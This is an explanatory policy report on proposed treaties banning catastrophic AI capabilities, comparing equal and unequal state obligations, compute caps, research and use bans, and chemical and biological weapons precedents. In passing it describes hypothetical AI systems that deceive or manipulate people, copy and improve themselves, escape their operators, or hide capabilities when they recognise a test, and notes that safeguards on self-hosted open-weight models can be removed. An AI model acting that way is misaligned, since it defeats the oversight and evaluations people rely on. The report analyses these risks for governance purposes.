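# Treaties to Prohibit Catastrophic AI Capabilities: Equal and Unequal Obligations Among States

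## What a ban on catastrophic AI would have to do, and how its burdens can be shared

A treaty to prohibit catastrophic AI capabilities would commit states not to build, or let anyone on their territory build, AI systems that could cause mass death or a permanent loss of human control. No such treaty exists as of December 2026. Several research groups have drafted or outlined one, borrowing heavily from older agreements on nuclear arms, chemical weapons and the environment. These groups have to decide how low to set the limits, how to check compliance, and whether every state should have the same obligations when some have far more to give up than others.

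### The harms, and the trouble with acting alone

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, lists the risks that signatories might want to reduce: harm from autonomous AI systems, up to and including human extinction; military AI and a breakdown of mutual deterrence; catastrophic misuse, such as an engineered pandemic; and economic problems such as rising unemployment. A ban is poorly suited to reducing unemployment, and the drafts aim at the graver harms. Their target can be called a "catastrophic capability", meaning an AI system's ability to do something that could cause mass death or permanent loss of human control, such as design novel weapons or escape its operators.

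The worst fears concern artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive work. Nobody is certain that it can be built. If it is, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) warns that the system might deceive or manipulate people, copy itself, and improve itself past the point where humans could intervene. The paper cites surveys of more than 2,700 researchers in which between 38% and 51.4% gave at least a 10% chance to disasters of this size, and it uses 15% in its own model of a race. These figures are rough because they are opinions about a technology that does not exist yet. Still, a state that believes the chance is even 10% has a strong reason to want a ban, provided the ban works.

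The best-known public call for a prohibition is the Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that the work will proceed "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. Its signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. In FLI's polling, 64% of Americans wanted development to wait until superintelligence is demonstrably safe and controllable. Roussel and colleagues, two of whom are affiliated with FLI, add that a Reuters/Ipsos poll corroborates this. The Statement does not specify which states would have to do what.

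If one country, say the United States, wrote that demand into its own law, its citizens would still be exposed to a superintelligence built elsewhere. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that published a draft treaty in November 2025, rests much of its case on this point. Its *Summary* of the draft describes superintelligence created anywhere as a threat to every state's national security.

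Misuse crosses borders too. In June 2026 the Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download it and run it on their own machines. The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gave it ten tasks that required building software exploits, and it refused none of them. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), people who host an open-weight model themselves can get around any safeguards it has.

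Rivalry is another obstacle, because if either the United States or China stops alone, it falls behind the other, and each can see a proposal to pause as helping its rival. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, which warned that a one-sided moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The institute pointed to Alibaba, whose chief executive had just announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, made a similar argument in September 2026. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, set his remarks beside the views of Chinese experts, who saw the whole American debate, including the calls to slow down, as an attempt to contain China.

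A ban by the United States alone would probably delay the danger without removing it. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, divides Chinese capability into a homegrown part (domestic chips, talent and data) and a part derived from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage and distillation. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, and it may be happening on a large scale. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), by the Washington think tank SCSP, repeats an allegation by the American developer Anthropic that four Chinese firms used some 49,000 fraudulent accounts to draw at least 44.8 million exchanges from its Claude models. If the American-derived part is large, a halt in the United States would slow Chinese developers as well. Nobody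 can say by how much, because, as SCSP concedes, benchmark scores cannot separate what Chinese engineers achieved themselves from what they extracted. The homegrown part would keep growing either way.

### Who builds frontier AI, and how far apart the two leading states are

The contest to build the most capable AI is largely among three American companies: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts this with China, where dozens of firms build competitive models. DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund and Z.ai out of Tsinghua University. Meituan, a food-delivery company, joined them in June 2026 with a model it had trained entirely on Chinese chips. Because a treaty binds states, and each state must then bind its own companies, the same ban would require the United States to monitor a handful of firms and China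 to monitor dozens.

The research group Epoch AI combines results from more than fifty benchmarks into a single index. By that index, every frontier model from 2023 to December 2025, when the data end, came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months. In working out what signatories would want, Finke assumes that the seven-month gap will persist.

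Tests from 2026 found lags both longer and shorter than seven months. In April, CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. In July, it judged GLM-5.2 roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which had come out six months earlier, and level in hacking skill with an Anthropic model four months older.

Then, on July 16, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. It beat the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models in a test of front-end coding, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), and the newsletter Interconnects cut its estimate of the gap from a debated six to nine months down to three to five. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi guessed that the gap was six months, and at least four, partly because K3 probably does better on benchmarks than in practical use. UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber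 Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American test, found it significantly worse at hacking than the most recent frontier models.

Other reports make the race sound like a tie. Caixin Global (2026) relayed a finding from Stanford's AI Index that the top American and Chinese models were 2.7% apart, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a figure of around 3% in October. These numbers conflict with the others less than they seem to. On Epoch's index, SCSP gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 a score of 163 and Kimi K3 a score of 158. Five points out of 163 is also about 3%. (The percentages come from different tests, so the match is only an illustration.)

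Epoch AI found that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the same five points take a little over four months. That rate may be out of date, however. Epoch AI reports that in 2026 the best open-weight models have lagged closed ones by an average of eight points and four months, which works out to two points a month. At that speed, five points take two and a half months. A small lead in points can therefore amount to months, and each month of lead is worth more when the frontier moves faster.

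A fair working range for the gap in late 2026 is four to eight months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in late November that it may widen to nine months under pressure from export controls and a crackdown on distillation. These comparisons mostly cover released models, not those that developers keep in-house.

The gap in chips is much larger. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire (2025) compared the product plans of Nvidia and Huawei, the main American and Chinese designers of AI chips. At the end of 2025, the best American chip was about five times as powerful as Huawei's best, and Nvidia also makes far more chips. Even if Huawei had produced 800,000 AI chips in 2025, double the highest public estimate, their total computing power would have been about 5% of that of Nvidia's output. Under more likely assumptions, the share was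 below 3%, and McGuire projected that it would keep falling through 2027.

McGuire's figures may overstate the gap a little. McGuire wrote to defend American export controls, and the figures for 2026 and 2027 are forecasts. They also count what Huawei makes, which is less than what Chinese firms can use, since these firms may rent American chips through the cloud. The US government had just agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China, and McGuire estimates that three million of them in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. Even so, the United States is still clearly the leader, the state with the most capable AI, and China is the follower, the state next behind it. The American lead is a matter of months in models and roughly twenty to one in annual chip output.

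### How a treaty comes to bind a state

The first stage of making a treaty is negotiating a text. MIRI does not expect the United States and China to agree on one in a single step. It outlines a gradual approach in which they would first jointly promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, then set up secure channels between officials and give advance notice of major training runs, and only after that bargain over verifiable limits. The two governments' talks in 2026 have not produced a treaty text.

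A government next signs the treaty, which endorses the text and signals that it intends to seek consent at home. The treaty's limits do not bind it yet, but the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets the general rules for treaties, obliges it not to defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. A state commits itself to the limits by ratifying the treaty, which means giving formal consent under its own constitution. In the United States, the president needs the approval of two thirds of the Senate. In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides.

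Even a ratified treaty has no effect until it enters into force, usually after a set number of ratifications, and drafters can make a serious mistake in choosing that number. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it. Two of them, the United States and China, signed in 1996 but have not ratified, and thirty years later the treaty is still not in force. A treaty between two states avoids this problem, but it leaves all other states free, because a treaty binds only the states that consent to it. Consent is also hard to withdraw. Under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention, which Finke quotes, a party may leave as the treaty provides or with the agreement of all the other parties.

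### Equal in what respect?

A symmetric regime is a treaty that sets the same limits and duties for every party. An asymmetric regime sets different limits, duties, timetables or rights for different parties. The distinction is less clear when applied to numbers.

Suppose the leader runs 1,000 units of compute, the processing power used to train or run AI, and the follower runs 200. A unit could be, say, ten thousand standard chips. A treaty that caps each at 100 units is symmetric by the definition above, because its text is the same for both. Yet the leader must shut down 900 units, or 90% of its compute, while the follower shuts down 100, or 50%. The leader also loses its five-to-one advantage.

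The leader's negotiators might well call that unfair and propose that each side cut by the same percentage instead. The follower's negotiators would answer that equal percentage cuts would keep their country in second place permanently. Both sides would be asking for equality. The table shows how four rules, each "equal" in some sense, would affect the two states.

| Rule | Leader keeps | Follower keeps | Leader's cut | Follower's cut | Ratio afterwards |
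|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of 100 units each | 100 | 100 | 90% | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| Each gives up half | 500 | 100 | 50% | 50% | 5 to 1 |
| Each gives up 100 units | 900 | 100 | 10% | 50% | 9 to 1 |
| Cap of 200 units each | 200 | 200 | 80% | 0% | 1 to 1 |

Under the first three rules, the follower always ends with 100 units, while the leader's holding ranges from 100 to 900. So "equal" means very little until someone specifies in what respect the parties are to be equal, and there are at least six possibilities.

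A treaty can be equal or unequal in what it allows each party to have once it is fully in effect. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 was openly unequal, letting the United States, Britain and Japan keep battleships in the ratio 5 to 5 to 3. A treaty can also be equal or unequal in how much each party must cut to reach the permitted level. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union both went down to zero, but the Soviets had to destroy 1,846 missiles and the Americans 846.

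The timetable also affects how the burden is shared. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, gave developing countries ten extra years before its limits applied to them. In the invented case, a common deadline of three years would require the leader to retire 300 units a year, nine times the follower's rate of about 33.

Inspections can intrude more on some states than on others. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires states without nuclear weapons to open all their nuclear material to international inspectors, but does not require this of the five states it recognises as nuclear powers. A uniform rule can also burden states unequally. If the leader keeps its compute in ten large sites and the follower spreads its compute over forty small ones, a rule that opens every site to inspectors means four times as many visits for the follower.

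The fifth respect is payments and benefits, which covers who funds the treaty, who receives compensation, and who gets access to the technology's safe uses. The Montreal Protocol has a fund that helps developing countries meet their costs. In the example, the leader might ask for compensation for its 900 idle units, and the follower might ask to use the leader's medical AI in return for giving up the chance to catch up.

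Finally, states can differ in legal status, meaning their votes, vetoes and membership of a privileged class. A treaty can set the same limits for every state and still give them unequal status. The MIRI draft, for example, puts the same ceiling on everyone's training runs but at first gives only the United States and China the power to veto changes.

Negotiators cannot make a treaty equal in every respect. When two states start with different amounts of what is being limited, a common cap forces them to cut by different percentages. The exception is a cap of zero, under which both lose 100% whatever they started with. That may be part of why total bans are easier to present as fair. Under a ban on superintelligence, neither side would have any to destroy, but each would give up the prospect of building it. The leader would be giving up a nearer prospect, because it could expect to build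 superintelligence some months before the follower.

The real starting positions are also more lopsided than 1,000 and 200. If McGuire's ratio for yearly chip output also applied to the chips in use, the figures would be nearer 1,000 and 50. A cap of 100 units would still remove 90% of the leader's compute, while the follower could double what it has. A rule that capped both countries' models at today's American level of capability would instead require the leader to stop advancing its models at once, while the follower could continue for another four to eight months before reaching the limit.

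## Deciding what to prohibit: capabilities, computing power, research or uses

A cap on chips and a cap on capability burden the same two states very differently, so drafters have to decide what to prohibit before they can say who bears the burden. The main options are to prohibit dangerous capabilities, large amounts of compute, certain kinds of research, or harmful uses.

Suppose states worry that an AI system could help an untrained person make a pandemic virus. A capability ban would forbid building a system able to give that help. A compute cap would forbid using more than a fixed number of floating-point operations (FLOP, the individual calculations a chip performs) to train any system, in the hope that only large systems can give that help. A research ban would forbid work on the methods that make AI this capable, and a use ban would forbid using AI to make the virus.

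### Capabilities, and the call for red lines

A capability clause might read: "No party shall develop or possess an AI system that enables a person without scientific training to produce a pandemic pathogen." This prohibits the dangerous capability itself, however little compute the system took to train. But an inspector can apply the clause only by testing the system, and the parties have to agree beforehand on the task and the result that would make a system prohibited. Without that agreement, if 5% of novices succeed at a laboratory task with a search engine and 8% succeed with the AI, it is unclear whether the system violates the clause.

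The best-known campaign for limits of this kind is the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which two nonprofits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched at the United Nations in September 2025. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award. It urges governments to agree on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The campaign endorses no particular line, but its examples include limits on what AI systems can do, such as copying or significantly improving themselves without human authorisation, and on what people do with them, such as delegating nuclear launch decisions to them.

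The examples still need much drafting. The line on self-improvement covers both developing and deploying such a system, but the line on weapons of mass destruction covers only deployment, so a company could keep a weapons-capable model in its laboratory. One hacking example is discovering software flaws at a pace that "systematically outpaces defensive patching cycles". Under that wording, a model could be legal while defenders patch quickly and become illegal if they slow down. Z.ai is among the organisations that signed the call, and its GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten exploit-building tasks in CAISI's test. Only an agreed test could settle whether GLM-5.2 crosses the hacking line.

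Tests of AI capabilities are still immature. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) lists three difficulties: making sure that the inspector has the right model, protecting both sides' secrets during the test, and making the test informative. Scher and Thiergart expect engineering to help with the first two, but the third depends on a science of evaluation that they describe as in its early stages. A system that recognises a test might also hide what it can do.

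Timing is a further problem, because a developer can test a system only once some version of it exists, and for superintelligence that may be too late. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, by a group of Chinese and Western scientists, tried to deal with this by shifting the burden of proof from inspectors to developers. Developers would have to use rigorous testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proof to show that their systems will not cross a line. The parties would still have to agree on what counts as a convincing demonstration.

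Governments have accepted a few limits on uses, as the Global Call for AI Red Lines points out. The American and Chinese leaders agreed in 2024 that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons, and UNESCO's 193 member states have adopted a recommendation to prohibit AI-based social scoring and mass surveillance. Governments have not reached the broader, enforceable agreement that the campaign wants, and the campaign's deadline is less than a month away. Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, called for international red lines in September 2026, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) followed two weeks later, with 22 leaders and ministers as its first signatories, including those of Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore. It asks UN members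 to explore an institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The call would prohibit nothing, and neither the American nor the Chinese president signed it. In a speech to the General Assembly that week, President Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

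A common framework for evaluating frontier models may be the most useful step towards a capability ban. In the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), policymakers, researchers and developers committed themselves to such a framework, with shared technical standards, which would give treaty drafters a starting point if it is produced. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that on 23 November the UN Secretary-General gave member states a looser target, a framework for managing AI risks within a year. That deadline is about eleven months after the date the campaign had asked for, and the framework need not contain any prohibitions.

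### Compute, and how a cap loosens

A compute clause is much easier to write: "No party shall train, or permit anyone to train, an AI system with more than 10²⁴ FLOP." Inspectors can use the number of chips, their speed and the hours they ran to work out the most computation a data centre could have done, without needing to understand the model.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) is an early full draft of a treaty based on limiting computing power. Its two thresholds are the same for every party. Above the "Moratorium Threshold" of 10²⁴ FLOP, states must prohibit the development, possession and use of AI systems, civilian or military. Between that and a "Danger Threshold" of 10²¹ FLOP, developers must show that they follow safeguards, such as outside audits and risk assessments.

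A thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at 40% of their top speed, would perform roughly 10²⁴ FLOP in a month. One H100 would perform 10²¹ in the same time, so the lower threshold would have obliged states to regulate work that a student could do on a single rented chip. The draft's upper threshold would have outlawed possessing OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, which Epoch AI estimates took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train.

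The draft's definitions also mistakenly count only 32-bit operations, while developers do most of their training in 16-bit or lower-precision arithmetic. Read literally, the cap would count very little of the computation in the training runs it is meant to stop. Redrafting one line could fix this, but developers would have strong reason to look for similar gaps.

Other gaps are harder to close. Scher and Thiergart say the size of a training run is only sometimes a proxy for risk, and think limits may eventually have to cover further training after the main run, or the running of finished models. A violator could also split one large run among many small sites.

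Above all, the same amount of compute produces more capability every year. Finke argues that even a cap set below the levels in common use would not pause AI development, because better data and algorithms would continue to improve the models.

A fixed cap on compute would loosen as algorithms became more efficient. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) studied language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, an efficiency gain of 2.8 times a year. If that rate continued after a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP took effect, the compute needed would halve four and a half times in three years. A developer could then stay within the cap and match the performance that had required about 23 times as much compute when the cap began.

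| Years after the cap takes effect | Compute that a 10²⁴ FLOP run is worth, at the original efficiency | Cap that would hold capability at its original level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 1 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 2 | 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 3 | 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 4.4 × 10²² FLOP |

So after three years, a legal training run would produce a model as capable as one that needed 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the start. If the treaty had taken effect at the end of 2023, developers could by now be training a model like GPT-4 under a cap meant to prevent it.

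The factor of 23 is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues give a range of five to 14 months for the halving time, so the three-year factor could be anywhere from six to nearly 150. The treaty might slow the gains, because researchers find many improvements by running large experiments and some may work only in large models, but the estimate also leaves out gains from training done after the main run. A loosening cap would still hold back a great deal of growth. If developers could instead quadruple their compute each year, roughly the trend Epoch AI has measured, the combined growth over three years would be about 1,400-fold rather than 23-fold.

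The parties could keep up by lowering the cap, as in the table's last column. Miotti and Wasil foresaw this, and their draft provides for a conference in Geneva at least once a year to review the thresholds. But its article on revisions does not specify how many parties must agree to a change. Each reduction also makes the inspectors' work harder, because the number of H100s they have to notice running for a month falls from a thousand at the start to 44 three years later.

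### Research

A ban on research would target improvements in algorithms. It might read, "No party shall conduct, fund or permit research intended to reduce the compute needed to train general AI systems, or to enable such systems to improve themselves." MIRI's draft treaty pairs a compute cap with restrictions on research so that it limits algorithmic progress as well as compute.

Pressure to limit AI self-improvement grew in 2026. In July, more than 1,300 AI developers and corporate leaders warned that they "could be close to automating AI research", according to the Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*. The organisers of the red-lines campaign took up the issue in September, when they and other groups published AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026*. It urges governments to limit recursive self-improvement (AI that improves itself) until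 it can be done safely. Each company now sets its own limit and judges whether it has crossed it. The statement asks governments to turn those limits into one common threshold that outsiders verify.

It is hard to say what an inspector would measure. A better algorithm can be a few lines of code, and its inventor can test it without exceeding the number of chips the treaty allows. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) list the protection of algorithmic secrets as an open research question, along with what levers exist besides compute and security. For now, most of the evidence would have to come from people. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to work for a wide range of claims, including those about how a company develops its models. Automated research may be easier to detect than research by one person, because thousands of AI agents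 running experiments would need a lot of chips.

A research ban cannot undo what researchers have already published or make people forget methods they have kept secret. It would also prohibit much harmless work, because a technique that makes a dangerous model cheaper to train will often do the same for a model that reads X-rays. Universities and small companies cannot afford to waste compute, so they would lose more from such a ban than their contribution to the danger would justify.

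### Uses, and what chemical weapons can teach

A ban on uses would be the least disruptive. A clause such as "No party shall use AI, or permit its use, to develop biological weapons" would not require anyone to switch off a chip or delete a model. Inspectors would look for signs of the forbidden activity, such as a weapons laboratory or an automated launch system, and would often find them only after the harm had begun.

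A ban on uses leaves the capability in place. A government could keep its promise for ten years and then break it in an afternoon, and a thief who stole the model would have made no such promise. A ban on uses also does little to prevent loss of control, because an AI system could escape its operators without anyone using it for that purpose.

The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, had a related problem, because many poisons have ordinary uses. Chlorine disinfects water, but The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?* explains that it becomes a chemical weapon when someone releases it to harm or kill. The negotiators could not sensibly ban chlorine itself, and a ban limited to a list of known weapons would have been out of date as soon as a chemist invented a new one.

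Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention (as published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which administers the treaty) counts every toxic chemical as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against chemical attack. The types and quantities must also be consistent with that purpose. This rule, called the general-purpose criterion, covers even chemicals that nobody has invented yet.

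The Chemical Weapons Convention also has three schedules, or lists, that guide inspections. In the OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals*, Schedule 1 covers chemicals with a high potential for forbidden use and little or no peaceful use, while Schedule 3 may include chemicals that industry produces in large commercial quantities. The annex states that the schedules do not define chemical weapons, so a poison missing from all three is still illegal as a weapon.

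The parties can also change the schedules without renegotiating the treaty. An ordinary amendment fails if a single state votes against it, and it takes effect only once every state that voted for it has ratified it. Under the quicker procedure in *Article XV* of the Convention, the OPCW's Executive Council recommends a change to the schedules, and the change passes if no party objects within 90 days. If a party objects, the full conference of the parties decides.

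The parties first changed the schedules after an attack in March 2018, when someone used a Novichok, a nerve agent of Soviet origin, against the former Russian agent Sergei Skripal in England. In October 2018, Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed listing two families of Novichoks. Russia, which Britain blamed for the attack, made a rival proposal and then objected to theirs. The conference adopted both proposals in November 2019, after Russia dropped one element of its own (Costanzi and Koblentz, *Updating the CWC*, 2020). The changes took effect on 7 June 2020 (OPCW, *Consolidated Text of the Changes to Schedule 1*, 2019). The general-purpose criterion had already made it illegal to use Novichoks as weapons, but listing them added duties to declare them and to admit inspectors.

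An AI treaty could borrow this division of labour. A permanent clause would prohibit systems with catastrophic capabilities, and an annex would list the FLOP thresholds and tests that trigger an inspection. A developer who found a way to build a forbidden system with 10²² FLOP would then still be breaking the treaty, even if the annex still set a higher threshold. Miotti and Wasil's draft partly does this, because it defines and prohibits human-level AI and superintelligence as well as setting thresholds. But it defines human-level AI as "human-level performance at a wide variety of intellectual tasks", which arguably fits today's leading models. A permanent clause needs more precise wording, or the parties will argue over whether existing systems already breach it.

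The annex would also need a faster procedure than the one for the chemical weapons annex. At the eight-month halving rate, a fixed compute cap would have loosened more than fivefold in the time it took to list the Novichoks. The parties could instead adopt a cap that falls automatically each year unless they vote to stop it.

The purpose part of the criterion applies less well to AI. Quantities help chemical inspectors judge purpose, since a firm that holds tonnes of a nerve-agent ingredient but has no product to make from it can be asked to explain why. The same software file can be used to write school lessons or malware, and copying it costs almost nothing. The Convention exempts research, medical and pharmaceutical laboratories from declaring Schedule 1 chemicals if they make less than 100 grams a year, but it is hard to think of a similarly harmless quantity of a dangerous model.

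A criterion based on purpose is even less suited to loss of control. A company building superintelligence would probably intend to cure diseases and make money, which are peaceful purposes, so a rule modelled on Article II would allow it to proceed. The criterion works for deliberate misuse, such as adapting a model to attack power grids. To cover systems that could be dangerous whatever their makers intend, the treaty would need a prohibition that doesn't depend on purpose.

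### Which state gains from each ban

The United States and China would want to prohibit different things. A ban on uses best suits the country that is ahead in AI. The United States would keep its models, chips and researchers, while China would promise not to use some capabilities it did not yet have.

A research ban would probably favour the leader too. American firms have far more chips, and better algorithms are one of the main ways Chinese developers can make up the difference. If algorithms stopped improving, the American advantage in chips would matter more. Compliance might also be uneven. Many Chinese developers release their models' weights and describe their methods, so it would be easy to see if they stopped publishing, while a halt to publication would change little for the leading American companies, which already keep theirs secret.

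By contrast, a common cap on training runs would reduce the American advantage in chips. The United States and China can both easily assemble the chips for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, so with a cap at that level, the American surplus would no longer allow a bigger model. It would still allow more experiments at once and more copies of the finished system, so China might also press for a cap on total chips. Competition would shift towards algorithms and data, where the country that is behind has a better chance of overtaking the leader.

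A capability ban set near today's American level would let China catch up, so the choice of tests matters greatly. American and British government bodies already test Chinese models, and China is unlikely to accept a limit that only those bodies can measure.

These effects could partly cancel out in a treaty that combined several bans. China would gain from a compute cap but lose from a ban on algorithmic research. An American negotiator who accepted the cap would therefore have good reason to ask for the research ban too, even though it would be the hardest for inspectors to check.

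## Equal obligations for every party: the chemical weapons model and the AI drafts that resemble it

The obvious way to share a treaty's burden is to give every party the same rules. The Chemical Weapons Convention does this more thoroughly than almost any other arms agreement. The OPCW has 193 member states, and none of them may keep chemical weapons.

### One rule for 193 states

The Chemical Weapons Convention places the same duties on every state that joins, whether Russia or Luxembourg. Each promises never to develop, make, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons. Within 30 days of joining, it must declare any weapons and weapons factories it has. It must then destroy them while OPCW inspectors watch, and it normally pays for the destruction and the inspectors. Its ordinary chemical companies must accept routine inspections if they handle more than set amounts of the listed chemicals.

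Voting power is nearly as equal as the obligations. The OPCW's members elect its 41-seat Executive Council by region. Some seats go to countries with large chemical industries, so the biggest producers nearly always have one, but no country has a veto.

The burden of complying was very unequal. According to NACWC, the Indian government's authority for the Convention, eight states declared weapons, amounting to 72,304 tonnes. The other parties had nothing to destroy. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington nonprofit, puts Russia's share at about 41,000 tonnes and the American share at about 31,000 tons, so the two countries held more than nine tenths of the total.

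Russia and the United States both finished destroying their chemical weapons late. The Convention took effect in April 1997 and required each possessor to destroy 1% of its most dangerous chemical weapons within three years, 20% within five, 45% within seven and all of them within ten. A state that had difficulty meeting the deadline could ask for up to five more years. Russia and the United States did so, citing technical complications and environmental concerns, but both missed the extended deadline of April 2012. The other members let them continue under extra reporting rules. Russia finished in September 2017. The United States finished on 7 July 2023, more than 11 years after the extended deadline, when workers at the Blue Grass plant in Kentucky destroyed the last rocket filled with sarin, a nerve agent. Although the Convention requires each possessor to pay for destroying its own weapons,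 the United States and other countries covered part of Russia's costs.

Even so, every tonne that a member declared is gone, and inspectors verified it. The worst failures concern what members did not declare.

### Syria, Russia and unequal enforcement

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and the OPCW oversaw their destruction. But Syria had kept some weapons and went on using them. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) reported that the organisation's investigators had found that a Syrian air force helicopter probably dropped at least one gas cylinder on a cave system at Kafr Zeita in October 2016, injuring 35 people. Inspectors have found 26 problems in Syria's declarations since 2014 and have resolved only seven.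 More than 100 sites may have been involved in the programme.

The government responsible fell in December 2024, and its successor has let the inspectors back in, but they still have trouble keeping track of items. In January 2026, they went to a military base near Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared cylinders, and Syrian officials told them the cylinders had disappeared. The next day, the officials said someone had taken the cylinders to a scrapyard a month earlier, where they had reportedly been destroyed. In August, inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs that the old government had never declared, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026).

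Russia's case is more worrying for anyone designing a treaty among great powers. The OPCW confirmed in 2017 that Russia had destroyed all the chemical weapons it had declared. The Novichok attack on Sergei Skripal in England followed six months later. In February 2026, five European governments told the OPCW that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, who died in an Arctic prison in 2024, had been poisoned with the toxin epibatidine. OPCW laboratories have also found CS, a riot-control gas that the Convention forbids as a method of warfare, in several battlefield samples from Ukraine. Russia and Ukraine accuse each other of using chemical weapons.

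The OPCW has not named a culprit for Navalny's poisoning or for the use of gas in Ukraine. Its members gave it a standing mandate to identify perpetrators only in Syria. The Director-General told the Executive Council in March 2026 that members should decide case by case whether to extend this mandate to other countries. The staff had no authority to act on their own initiative on reports of chemical attacks in Sudan.

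Penalties have differed as well. In 2021, the members suspended Syria's right to vote. They restored its rights in July 2026, according to *OPCW restores Syria's rights and privileges with broad international support* (Eyon, 2026), an article for the Syrian state news agency. Russia has kept its vote, although it lost an election for its seat on the Executive Council in 2023. So the Convention has the same rules for everyone, but its members have enforced them more firmly against a weak state than against a strong one. An equal AI treaty would probably have the same problem, and strong states would be the most able to break it.

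### The same promise without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, also applies the same rules to every party and has almost as many members as the Chemical Weapons Convention. No party may develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. But the convention has no inspectors, and members are not legally required to submit the yearly reports they exchange. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

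The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that held the treaty's official documents, yet it greatly expanded its biological weapons programme around the time the treaty took effect. Much of the programme was inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. It employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In April 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it, and foreign governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992.

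Veterans of the Soviet programme later said they had assumed that the Americans were cheating too. The United States had given up its biological weapons in 1969. Inspections might have revealed the Soviet programme sooner and shown Soviet officials that there was no American programme to match. Negotiators spent years on an inspection protocol, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put secrets at risk.

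Biological weapons are harder to inspect for than chemical ones, because a small laboratory can grow a dangerous quantity from a few cells. AI resembles both. The chips for a large training run fill buildings and use a great deal of electricity, so inspectors could look for them much as they look for chemical stockpiles. An improvement to an algorithm would be harder to find because, like a bacterial culture, it is easy to hide and copy.

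### The MIRI agreement, article by article

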